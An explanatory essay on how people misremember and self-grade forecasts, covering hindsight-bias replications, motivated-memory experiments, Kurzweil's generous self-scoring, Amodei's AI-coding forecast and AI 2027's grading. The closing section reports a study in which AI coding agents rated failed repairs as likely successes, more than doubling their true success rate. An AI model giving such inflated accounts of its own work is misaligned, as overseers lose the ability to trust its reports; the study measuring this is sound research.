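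Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had conflicting results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replication studies, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment very closely with 890 people and found a mean d of 0.60, well above the average in either meta-analysis. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists another success by the same team, who repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found a d of 0.40.

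Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. An exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave a d of 0.12, with a published confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. The estimate is so far from the middle of that interval that one of the three numbers may be a misprint, so it is unclear whether the pooled result excludes an effect of zero.

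The other failure is a 2024 work by Pinto. FORRT quotes it as finding no significant difference, in almost the same words that Seda and colleagues use, and the two may well be reports of one project. One FORRT page for *Inaction Inertia Effect* (Borborema, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), another replication in Brazil, lists Leonardo Restani Seda Pinto as an author, and a second page for the same article lists him as Leonardo Seda. If the two reports are from one project, the count is one success and one failure.

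Sample size probably doesn't explain the disagreement, although the Brazilian sample was less than half the size of Chen and colleagues'. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly among five groups, one given no outcome and four given an outcome, each group had about 86 people. Comparing two groups of that size would detect a true d of 0.60 about 98% of the time and a true d of 0.39 about 73%. The effect may be weaker in some populations, or more sensitive to the wording of the task, than the 1975 article suggested.

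All of these attempts concern the 1975 design, in which participants do not recall their own forecasts, so none of them, including Chen and colleagues' successful one, tested the Nixon study's findings.

### Warnings, other explanations and written records

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to prevent it. Blank, Musch and Pohl report that warnings had limited success from the start, and that sizeable reductions by other means typically took great effort. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies, although attempts to increase it worked. This finding compares different experiments, so it may partly reflect which tasks researchers chose when testing a remedy.

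Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about the remedy they recommend, "considering the opposite", which means thinking through how things could have turned out differently. In one study, physicians learned a patient's symptoms and the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than those who didn't, but still showed some. This is compatible with the findings of Guilbault and colleagues, since one remedy can work even if the average across many is discouraging.

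Imagining other outcomes to reduce hindsight bias can backfire if people try to think of too many. Most people can think of two ways an election might have gone differently, but thinking of ten is hard, and they may take the difficulty as a sign that the other outcomes were never plausible. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three.

Making a forecast does little to protect against hindsight bias if the forecaster later relies on memory. Fischhoff and Beyth also questioned 64 students who had made no forecasts before Nixon's trips, asking them afterwards what they would have predicted. More than 60% gave answers that leaned towards the actual outcomes, much like the students who had written forecasts down. The comparison is coarse, because Fischhoff and Beyth had to measure these students against the typical forecasts of others. Thinking harder about the original question may help more.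 Roese and Vohs cite evidence that people who think more deeply about a question and their answer at the time recall the answer more accurately and show less bias.

Preregistering predictions gives scientists a dated record of them, but it may not change how predictable their results feel. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, studied 351 researchers who were presenting posters at conferences. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, quotes their main result, a correlation of −0.01 between preregistering a study and finding its results expected afterwards. Blank and colleagues had not anticipated this, and concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The study relied on the researchers' reports of their own impressions. It also did not assign them to preregister or not, so differences between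 the two groups could have masked a benefit.

Neither study tested whether looking up an old forecast before grading it makes the score more accurate. Doing so should at least remove the errors in the Nixon table, because a student with the original questionnaire can read "30%" instead of reconstructing the number from memory.

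## Studies of how people remember their own performance

Hindsight bias changes people's memory of what they forecast. People who keep score from memory also have to remember the outcomes, and if they forget bad results more easily than good ones, they will have the same selective recall that improved the ten-forecast record. Economists have tested for this by telling people how well they did on a task, waiting, and then asking them what they had been told.

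### An IQ test and a month's delay

Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people an IQ test and then deliberately incomplete feedback on how they ranked. Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, repeated the design in Lyon. Their computer put each participant in a group of ten, picked three of the other nine at random, and showed whether the participant had ranked above or below each one. Feedback counted as good if the participant had beaten at least two of the three. Because of the random draw, two people with the same score could get opposite feedback, which lets researchers separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of being good at the test.

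Some of Zimmermann's participants estimated their rank straight after the feedback, and both good and bad feedback changed their estimates. Others gave their estimates a month later, when good feedback still had an effect but people who had received bad feedback were back to roughly what they had believed before it. Zimmermann asked a further group to recall the feedback itself after a month, and they remembered good feedback more accurately than bad.

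In the Lyon study, among participants whose mood Prati and Saucet had not tried to change, 89% correctly recalled good feedback and 75% correctly recalled bad feedback, a gap of 14 percentage points. They report that this is less than half of Zimmermann's gap, so his must have been more than 28 points. It is also double the gap Zimmermann found when he offered a much larger reward for correct recall, so that gap was about 7 points. In *Motivated Memory in Economics*, a review of the field, Amelio and Zimmermann (2023) add that the bias also weakened when participants knew in advance that they would have to state their beliefs again.

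If participants learned of the larger reward only when they were asked to recall the feedback, the reward can't have affected how well they stored the feedback a month earlier. In that case, some of the people who failed to recall bad feedback for a small reward must have been able to recall it with more effort, or been unwilling to report it.

A gap of the size found in Lyon would distort a remembered forecasting record only slightly. A forecaster with six hits and four misses who remembered 89% of the hits and 75% of the misses would recall, on average, 5.3 hits and 3 misses, a success rate of 64% instead of 60%. Zimmermann's larger gap would distort the record more.

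### Store managers and their rankings

People who take a single IQ test get one result, which they may never need again. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied about 230 managers at a chain of food and beverage stores who receive a full ranking of their performance every quarter. The ranking depends on profits, sales growth, an undercover shopper's rating and a regional manager's review. It determines a bonus typically worth about 22% of base salary.

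In late 2015 the researchers asked the managers to predict which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would land in, and to recall their exact rank from the second quarter, which they had learned roughly two months earlier. A correct prediction earned about $22, and a recalled rank within ten places of the true one earned $1.50.

Among the managers, 47% predicted a better quintile than they reached, and 17% predicted a worse one. These figures don't prove bias, because luck affects the ranking and some managers may have had good reasons for optimism. So Huffman and colleagues compared the predictions with a statistical forecast based on each manager's previous eight quarters. They could do this for only 77 managers, all with more than two years in the job. Of these, 48% were overconfident, meaning that they predicted a better quintile than the forecast did, and 21% were underconfident. In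 a simpler comparison with the quintile each manager had reached most often, 43% were overconfident and 25% underconfident.

Years of feedback did not seem to improve managers' predictions. Those with less than two years' experience predicted the right quintile 35.7% of the time, and those with more experience did so 35.2% of the time.

About a fifth of the managers recalled their second-quarter rank to within ten places. Another 56% remembered a better rank than they had achieved, and 24% a worse one. On average, the remembered rank was more than 30 places too good, in a chain of about 300 stores. Managers who had ranked near the top remembered their rank accurately. Those at the bottom could only err by remembering a better rank, which would produce some bias by itself, but managers in the middle also tended to err in that direction. The correlation between remembered and actual rank was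 0.71, so the managers were not making their ranks up.

Managers who remembered doing better also expected to do better. Huffman and colleagues controlled for the actual second-quarter result, other past results, age, sex and experience. Managers whose remembered performance was one standard deviation better predicted a finish about half a quintile higher. The effect of the actual result was about half as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Managers who remembered their results as better than they were were also more likely to be overconfident when judged against the statistical forecast, although that comparison covers only 75 people.

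This evidence is unusually strong because the firm's records showed Huffman and colleagues how well each manager had actually done, as well as most of the feedback the manager had received before making a prediction. The managers should have known their rank, since they had discussed it with a senior colleague. They also had little reason to boast, because the researchers promised not to show their answers to the firm.

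The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that flattering memories cause managers to make optimistic forecasts. They may, or managers who have forgotten their rank may guess it from the same high opinion of themselves that shapes their forecasts.

Huffman and colleagues tested whether private information could explain the managers' optimism. They built a model of a manager who learns rationally from past rankings, and 45% of the real managers were overconfident by its standard. Allowing for whatever private information best fitted the data reduced this only to 43%. When they let some of the model's managers misremember their rankings, 24% of the real managers were overconfident by this standard and 23% were underconfident. This last result overstates how well the model fits, because the researchers chose for each manager whichever type of memory best matched that manager's prediction.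 They report that when they gave every manager the same type of memory, the version with biased memory still fitted better than the others.

### Investors and their returns

In *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, Walters and Fernbach (2021) asked 411 American investors to recall the returns on the two investments that had affected their portfolios most in 2019. The investors then opened their financial statements and answered again.

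| | Average return from memory | Average return from statements |
|---|---|---|
| Investment with the largest effect | 44.1% | 39.8% |
| Investment with the second-largest effect | 40.6% | 33.5% |

Individual memories were much further off than these averages suggest. The reported test statistics imply that the errors had a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points, which means that many investors must have remembered their returns as lower than they were. For every 10 points by which investors overstated their past returns, they also expected to beat the market by about 2 points more over the next year.

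This evidence is weaker than the store chain's records, because the investors copied out the "actual" returns themselves. Nearly 89% said they had managed to open their statements, but Walters and Fernbach checked the figures of only two people. Investors could also name different stocks the second time, so the gap between remembered and actual returns may combine exaggerated gains with forgotten losses. A second study, in which 144 investors each listed up to ten trades, tested for the two separately and found that investors both exaggerated gains and forgot losses.

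In the third study, Walters and Fernbach had some of 366 investors look up their past trades while the rest relied on memory. Those who looked them up were less overconfident. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business-school publication, they also made fewer trades and spent less of a $500 stake. This study comes closer to showing cause and effect than the managers' study does, because the researchers decided who would rely on memory. But seeing losses in print might make even an investor who remembered them correctly less confident, so the result is better evidence that reading the record helps than that faulty memory caused the overconfidence.

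Laboratory experiments can control the returns people see. Amelio and Zimmermann describe experiments by Gödker and colleagues in which people divided money between a risky stock and a safe bond, then watched how the stock performed. People who had bought the stock later remembered too many of its gains and were too optimistic about it. Those with more biased memories were more likely to make the wrong decision about investing again. The average bias disappeared when the researchers paid much more for accurate recall.

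### Why someone might forget bad news

In 2002 the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed that people forget bad news about themselves because forgetting helps them. Amelio and Zimmermann explain the model as a conflict between a person's present and future interests. Suppose a student does badly in a practice exam in January. She knows that in March she will be tempted to study too little, and that she would work harder if she believed she had talent. This gives her a reason to make the January result less memorable, perhaps by throwing the paper away and never going over it. In March she decides how hard to work based on what she still remembers.

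If the student knows that she tends to forget bad results, she ought to be suspicious when she can't remember any. The model allows for this. Let b be the probability that bad news arrives, and assume that otherwise no news does. If r is the probability that she remembers bad news, then the chance that a blank memory hides some is

b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + 1 − b]

When b and r are both one half, the chance that a student with a blank memory has forgotten bad news is one third. A naive student treats a blank memory as proof that there was no bad news, and becomes overconfident. A student who understands her own habits puts the chance at one third, which is right on average. She is less overconfident than the naive student, but she is still too confident whenever she has forgotten bad news, because she should then have put the chance at 100%.

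Other versions of the theory don't need the conflict over effort. People may enjoy thinking well of themselves, or find it easier to convince others of something they believe. In all these versions, memory is a compromise between a flattering belief and the harm of being wrong. The experiments with larger rewards fit that idea, and so does a finding by Huffman and colleagues about the store chain. Managers remembered most accurately, and with the least flattery, the part of their bonus that depended on how neighbouring stores performed as a group.

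Amelio and Zimmermann also describe an experiment by Chew, Huang and Zhao that supports Bénabou and Tirole's original model less well. Months after an IQ test, participants looked at six questions, two of which had not been in the test, and said whether they had answered each one correctly. They tended to forget failures and to remember successes that had never happened. People who gave more weight to the present than to the future were more likely to invent successes but no more likely to forget failures, although the model predicts that they would forget more of them.

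### Mood and ordinary association

People in a good mood remember pleasant things more easily, and most people are in a fairly good mood most of the time. That could explain why they recall good feedback better, even if they have no motive to. People in a bad mood should remember bad feedback better if mood matters more than motive, but should still remember good feedback better if motive matters more.

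Prati and Saucet tested this by showing their 294 participants film clips just before asking them to recall the feedback. Some saw comedies, some neutral scenes, and some excerpts from *Schindler's List* and *American History X*. Prati and Saucet also surveyed 753 Americans online, who recalled their feedback after about ten days, and split them in half by usual mood. Each p-value below is the chance of a gap in favour of good feedback at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

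| Group | Recalled good feedback | Recalled bad feedback | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, neutral clips | 89% | 75% | 0.041 |
| Laboratory, comedies | 82% | 71% | 0.106 |
| Laboratory, distressing clips | 88% | 77% | 0.079 |
| Survey, better-mood half | 72% | 65% | 0.082 |
| Survey, worse-mood half | 74% | 63% | 0.011 |

People in every group recalled good feedback better than bad feedback. The evidence is only suggestive for those who watched the distressing clips, because there were 100 of them, split between good and bad feedback. It is firmer for the half of the survey respondents who were in a worse mood. People in a worse mood did not remember bad feedback significantly better than people in a better mood did (77% against 71% in the laboratory and 63% against 65% in the survey).

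Mood therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause, at least in people who are not depressed. Prati and Saucet cite meta-analyses in which the advantage for positive information disappeared in people with low mood and reversed in people with clinical depression. Their own survey result also lost statistical significance when they kept only the happiest and unhappiest quarters of the sample.

Researchers can't directly switch a person's wish for a good self-image on and off, so they infer it by excluding other explanations, and several remain after mood is ruled out. One is that memory works largely by association, so a cue brings similar things to mind. People who think of themselves as clever may recall a good test result more easily because it matches that belief, even if they would gladly remember the bad one. The film clips don't test this possibility, and larger rewards don't distinguish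 between these explanations either, because someone who searches harder will recover weak memories whatever made them weak.

Guessing could also produce a gap. People who have forgotten their feedback but think highly of themselves will guess that it was good, so those who did get good feedback will be right more often. But guessing does not easily explain another of Prati and Saucet's findings. When participants summarised the first session in their own words, those who had received bad feedback recalled fewer of the parts related to the IQ test.

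Some of the best evidence that motive affects memory comes from experiments on generosity. In one that Amelio and Zimmermann review, people who had chosen how to divide money with a stranger remembered the amounts better when they had picked the fairer option. The difference disappeared when a computer had made the choices. If it depended only on how pleasant the amounts were to remember, it should have appeared in both cases. Association could still explain the result if people link their own choices, but not a computer's, with the generous person they believe themselves to be.

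## Published forecasts graded by their authors and by outsiders

The store managers received a ranking every quarter, so the errors in their memories could be measured against the firm's files. People who make public predictions seldom face such a check. They usually judge for themselves whether they were right, and few write down the odds they had in mind.

Over almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts, who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field, to divide ten points among three possible outcomes of a political or economic question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's book, many experts later claimed to have given higher odds to what happened than they had. Some grew defensive when Tetlock's researchers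 pointed this out, according to a passage on the website Daily Speculations. Tetlock's work shows that professionals misremember in the same direction as students, but neither source gives the size of the shift, so the Nixon study remains the better guide to how far a remembered forecast moves.

Tetlock sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. The foxes forecast better and misremembered their forecasts less. They also changed their minds more when events surprised them. If an expert has stated odds, Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a surprise should change the expert's view. Foxes made about 59% of the change required by the rule and hedgehogs about 19%, and in some exercises the hedgehogs revised their views in the wrong direction. Hindsight bias may partly explain this,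 since an expert who remembers half expecting a surprise has less to reconsider. Dogmatism may also cause both the poor memory and the reluctance to revise.

Experts who could not deny that they had been wrong offered explanations. Many argued that they deserved credit for coming close, but almost none gave their rivals the same credit. Others said they had made the right mistake because they had erred on the side of caution. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such defences, and the hedgehogs still did worse. Some hedgehogs also complained that the questions covered too short a period to show the trends they had spotted. Collins notes that the hedgehogs held such different ideologies that only a few of them could have been right about the long run.

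### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made more than a hundred predictions about life in 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108. John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) quotes Kurzweil's own tally: 89 were entirely correct, 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years, 3 were partially correct, 2 were about ten years off and 1 was wrong. The first two groups make up 102 of the 108, or 94%.

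In October of the same year, Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, reviewed the book again and found 147 predictions for 2009. He graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, so by his grading 127 (86%) were entirely or essentially correct. He had divided the same book into more predictions than in January. The number he rated partially correct rose from 3 to 17, while the number he rated lower than that stayed at 3.

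Outsiders reached a very different result. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order. All of them graded at least ten, and one graded all 172. The grading was lenient about dates, since a statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

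The volunteers gave 531 verdicts: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false, 172 false and 58 undecided. Armstrong and colleagues put the share of true and weakly true verdicts at 42%, though the unrounded counts give 43%. The volunteer who graded everything supplied almost a third of the verdicts, but calculating each volunteer's percentages first and then averaging them changed the figures by only about a percentage point.

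Even with more lenient marking, the volunteers' score would have stayed well below Kurzweil's 86%. Leaving out the undecided verdicts raises it to 48%, and counting every verdict except a flat "false" as a success raises it to 68%. Kurzweil conceded that 2% of his predictions were wrong, whereas 32% of the volunteers' verdicts were "false" without qualification. The two sides divided the text differently, which could explain some of this difference, but they must also have disagreed outright about many predictions.

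A second group, on the volunteering website Youtopia, was harsher still. According to Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), 30% of its verdicts were true or weakly true and 57% were false or weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues regard that exercise as less rigorous because it had no blinding or random order.

### What counts as common

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". One critic marked this false. Kurzweil marked it true, because people carried computers in their shirt pockets, hung them from belt loops, pinned iPods to their blouses and wore hearing aids with computers inside. He was right if a phone in a pocket counts as "embedded" in clothing, but mostly wrong if the word means built in. His book's examples of jewellery included rings and earrings, which suggests the stricter meaning, but a reader who prefers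 the looser one can still argue for it.

Kurzweil had also predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits on top of one another, would be in common use. In January 2010 he defended the prediction by writing that many if not most semiconductors of the day were 3D chips. By October he was making that claim only for image sensors and for chips with tiny mechanical parts, and he cited analysts who expected chips stacked by one leading method to make up 6% of the semiconductor market in 2015. IEEE Spectrum called 3D chips a niche product based on similar projections. Kurzweil kept the same verdict on his prediction even though his evidence for it had narrowed over those nine months.

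Kurzweil applied the word "common" differently to different predictions. When a critic objected that hardly anyone used displays that project images onto the eye, he answered that he had never said they would be common. He had said that people would commonly use translation software on the phone, and he defended that prediction by pointing to apps that reached smartphones near the end of 2009, while allowing that one could quibble over how common their use was. Either reading is reasonable on its own, but a grader who reads predictions literally when that helps and loosely when it doesn't will end up with a high score without misstating any facts about technology.

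Dividing the text into predictions leaves room for judgement too. In the discussion below *Assessing Kurzweil*, one volunteer described grading two statements about roads. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first false and the second true, then wondered why they counted as two predictions. Grading them separately gives a score of 50%, but they would be marked false as a single prediction. The correct statement also required no foresight, since local roads were already conventional in 1999.

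### Outsiders who disagree with each other

Kurzweil complained, with reason, that one critic had listed three of his accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest. Critics who choose which predictions to discuss can produce a record as misleading as that of a forecaster who forgets his misses. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this by covering the whole list in random order.

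*Assessing Kurzweil* could not rule out that its volunteers were wrong about the facts. Someone who doesn't know that a product exists will mark a correct prediction false, and Kurzweil probably knew more about new gadgets than most volunteers from an internet forum. One reader of the paper suggested showing graders Kurzweil's evidence for each prediction and counting how many changed their verdicts. That would separate disagreements about technology in 2009 from disagreements about what the predictions meant.

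The blogger Dan Luu, applying his own standards, graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and put their accuracy at 7%. An admirer of Kurzweil had cited the list in an article repeating the 86% figure.

| Grader | What they graded | Share counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong alone | 10 predictions chosen at random | 50% |
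| Nine volunteers | 172 statements | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | Predictions from the same book | 30% |
| Luu | A Wikipedia list | 7% |

Outside figures for Kurzweil's accuracy range from 7% to 50%, so nobody can say what his true accuracy was. The question may not have an answer until someone settles which predictions to count and what each one means. The table does show that even the highest outside figure is 36 points below the lower of Kurzweil's own two figures.

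None of the percentages is enough to judge whether Kurzweil is a good forecaster, because that depends on how hard the predictions were. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10% and the software engineer Steve Yegge 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, largely by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones. Luu warns that he picked the more accurate forecasters from memory, so they are not a fair sample. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive for such specific predictions made ten years ahead. They were much less impressed by Kurzweil's grading of himself, and concluded that he makes poor use of feedback. They advised giving more weight to his model of steady exponential progress in computing than to his personal judgement.

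### Late forecasts and false ones

Many of these disputes are about timing. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medical progress would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, according to Luu, Kurzweil expected this by 2029, so the date had moved back 18 years in 15 years. When a predicted date moves back faster than time passes, calling the forecast "late" is too generous, because waiting longer doesn't bring the date any closer.

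In March 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In September, with the six months up, he said that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. Only the top of that range would meet his forecast, and 70% would clearly miss it. About a month later, he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the 90% figure was "absolutely true". He limited the claim to many teams only when Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic.

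Ryan Greenblatt, whose Redwood Research post estimated that AI wrote around 50% of merged code, accepted that some teams had reached 90% but thought they were a minority. The two figures are compatible. If teams at 90% produce 30% of a company's code and AI writes a third of the rest, AI's share across the company is about 50%. Amodei's qualification was therefore accurate about a real achievement on some teams, but in making it he withdrew the claim he had just made about the company. Journalists repeated the claim without the qualification.

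Greenblatt charitably read the forecast as being about Anthropic, though Amodei had spoken of code in general. He also defended Amodei against a common misreading. Amodei had said that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all code, and many people repeated this as a firm prediction. The word "may" makes the statement consistent with any outcome, which protects the speaker but leaves the statement almost impossible to grade.

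Greenblatt also had a stake in the verdict, because he had predicted that Amodei would be wrong. He guessed that a full forecast from him would have scored a little over one "bit" better than Amodei's, meaning that it would have given what happened slightly more than twice the probability. But he hadn't written one down, so he was estimating afterwards what he would have said, and people who knew the outcome did this badly in Fischhoff's experiments. That is a reason to ignore his guess, but it doesn't affect his estimate of the code, which rests on other evidence.

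He did not think the forecast would stay false for long. He read Amodei as expecting 90% after about four and a half months, with roughly a 65% chance of reaching it within six. He himself expected it to take 9 to 15 months on a reasonable definition, two to three times as long as Amodei had allowed. That would put the date between December 2025 and June 2026.

In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a technology blogger revisited Amodei's forecast a year later, expecting to laugh at it. He concluded that Amodei had not been exactly right, but that AI might well be generating 90% or more of the new lines of code written that day. This was an unmeasured impression of programming as a whole, so it can't show when Anthropic passed 90% of merged code. The post also questioned what the percentage means, since much AI-written code goes into programs that nobody would otherwise have written.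 If programmers write as many lines as before and AI adds nine times as many, AI's share is 90% even though it has replaced none of the programmers' work. The share is a poor guide to how much faster the work gets done, which researchers have to measure separately.

If AI did reach the point of writing 90% of Anthropic's merged code in the spring of 2026, Amodei was right about the direction of programming but expected the change too soon. His forecast would have misled someone deciding in March 2025 how many programmers to hire for that autumn. For someone wondering whether AI would ever write most code, it would still have been a better guide than a sceptic's claim that it never would. His statement to Benioff was about the autumn of 2025, so if the share was about 50% then, the statement was false even if the share later reached 90%.

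### Authors who mark themselves down

The State of AI Report grades late predictions more strictly than Kurzweil does. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, and in 2019 it graded this a miss. Chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022, but the grade has not changed. The report also counts as a miss its 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which came true after the year was up.

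Kurzweil would have called both "essentially correct". Under the stricter rule, his own scores fall from 94% to 82% in the January count and from 86% to 78% in the October count. Lateness is therefore a small part of his disagreement with the outside graders, who had already allowed two extra years.

The annual review's authors are less strict about partial hits, which are predictions that went in the right direction but failed a specific condition. The event may have been smaller than predicted, or the right trend may have come from the wrong company. This is the near miss that Tetlock's experts pleaded, except that here readers can see how many there are and take the credit away. For the 59 predictions made from 2018 to 2024 that matters only moderately. The success rate is 53% if partial hits earn nothing, 59% if they earn half credit and 66% if they earn full credit. But the ten predictions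 from 2025 produced 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses:

| Credit for a partial hit | 2018–2024 predictions | 2025 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 20% |
| Half | 59% | 45% |
| Full | 66% | 70% |

2025 was a very bad year for the forecasters under the strictest grading rule and slightly better than usual under the most lenient. Ten predictions are too few to show whether they did better or worse than usual, and a forecaster free to choose the rule each year could have reported steady improvement. The forecasters published both the strict and the half-credit figures for their whole record, and also reported where they do badly. With half credit for partial hits, their predictions about industry up to 2024 scored 75%, while those about geopolitics and about investment each scored 38%, although there were only four of each.

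In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared the first months of AI 2027, its detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, with what had happened. It measured how fast events had moved relative to the scenario instead of counting correct predictions. For the quantitative predictions, the overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's.

The group could have reported a higher score than 65%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors averaged by category instead, because seven of the 15 were about computing power and they thought other indicators mattered more for timing. That reason is defensible, but the choice of average affects the projected dates. An event that the scenario placed 20 months away would take about 31 months at a pace of 65% and 24 months at 84%.

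When the AI Futures Project published the scenario, it shared a graph of how the time horizon of AI models would grow, here meaning the length of coding task that a model completes 80% of the time. The graph contained an error, so its curve differed from the one the project's forecasting model should have produced. The project reported how real progress compared with both curves. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the correct curve and 0.66 times the pace predicted by the published one. A forecaster grading its own work could easily justify reporting only the 1.04, since the published curve was a mistake.

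A drawback of measuring pace is that hardly any prediction can fail outright. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5% by then and 81% at the end of the year. Graded as right or wrong, the prediction failed, but a pace measure treats it as one slow indicator that others can offset. Pace helps readers judge how far to shift the scenario's dates, which is how its authors used it, but it is less informative about how often they are right. Amodei's forecast would also have had a pace, of 30% to 50%, if it came true when Greenblatt expected.

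The group graded its qualitative predictions more leniently, judging most of them to be on pace. The scenario had described coding agents that take instructions through the office chat programs Slack and Teams. The authors did not think agents had seen especially heavy use there, but they considered the spirit of the prediction correct because people were giving agents more autonomy. They also approved of their prediction that developers would update models frequently, though a reader objected that they had never specified how often. They admitted some misses, such as a predicted lead of three to nine months for the top developer, which they thought was really two months at most. Perhaps the qualitative predictions did keep pace better than the numerical ones, but the authors could not have judged a figure like 85% by the spirit of the prediction.

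### What fixed wording and published reasons achieve

Kurzweil graded himself generously even though the wording of his predictions had been fixed in print since 1999. He also published his reasons, defending his predictions in detail in an October 2010 review of more than 140 pages. If those two safeguards were enough, his score should have been close to the volunteers'.

Because the forecasts were on record, people could check Kurzweil's grading, and arguments were about what the forecasters' words meant rather than what they had said. Armstrong could give volunteers the same sentences Kurzweil had graded, which would have been impossible if the predictions had survived only in Kurzweil's memory or he had quietly reworded them. A reader can also compare Kurzweil's two defences of the 3D chips and see that he narrowed the claim. Amodei's critics could likewise use recordings of his forecast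 and his later statements to compare "absolutely true" with "70, 80, 90%".

Precise conditions do more to prevent disputes over grading. The State of AI Report aims to give every prediction a named event, a threshold and a deadline. A prediction of a billion-dollar training run within a year leaves little to argue about compared with one that relies on the phrase "commonly used". Turning vague forecasts into ones that people can settle is a skill in itself. It also helps to decide in advance how to grade late and partial successes. Tetlock's experts would have had to do this if the allowances they wanted for themselves were to apply to their rivals too.

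It is unclear how much any of this made the annual review more honest. Authors who volunteer to publish their misses may already have been candid, and their predictions cover different subjects from Kurzweil's. A proper comparison would give all 69 predictions to independent graders, as Armstrong did with the 172 statements, and check whether they also rate about 48% as full hits. The published justifications would make that fairly easy.

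Kurzweil's predictions and those in the annual review had no probabilities attached, so even if everyone agreed on the grades, no one could tell whether the predictions made with the most confidence came true more often. Tetlock could measure his experts' calibration only because he had them divide ten points among the possible outcomes before anyone knew the answer.

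## Tests of whether models know when they have failed

Researchers can measure an AI model's calibration much as Tetlock measured his experts', but far more easily. They ask a model to estimate its chance of success, let it attempt the task, and have a program check the result. They can ask again during and after the attempt.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether models could estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question, and found that the models could partly predict which questions they would get right. But an agent repairing a program may take dozens of steps, and any of them can go wrong. Kaddour and colleagues therefore replaced "the probability that I know" with "the probability that I succeed".

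### Confidence before, during and after 100 coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs that change 107 lines across four files on average. Three models attempted the repairs, and automated tests checked whether each one worked. For each model, a separate agent built on it estimated the chance of success and could read the code but not run it.

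Before the work began, the estimating agent saw only the task and the existing code. Partway through, it saw the steps taken so far, and at the end it saw the finished repair. In another condition, it had to look for bugs in the finished repair before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
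| Predicted a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Predicted three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after the work and a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

After attempting the repairs, all three models estimated their success rate at more than twice its true value. Across all conditions, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful repairs put it below 30%.

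The fall in confidence during the work was little help in identifying the tasks that were going badly, although it looks like growing self-knowledge. At each stage, average confidence in the repairs that would succeed was within five points of average confidence in those that would fail. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points). Anyone who used these figures to decide when to stop an agent would have stopped good runs about as readily as bad ones.

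Claude's estimate rose from 17% to 61% when it could see a finished repair. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair draws attention away from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The agent that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success, because the repair depended on the exact name of an internal setting it could not look up. The agent that saw the finished code thought the logic seemed sound and gave 82%, but the repair failed.

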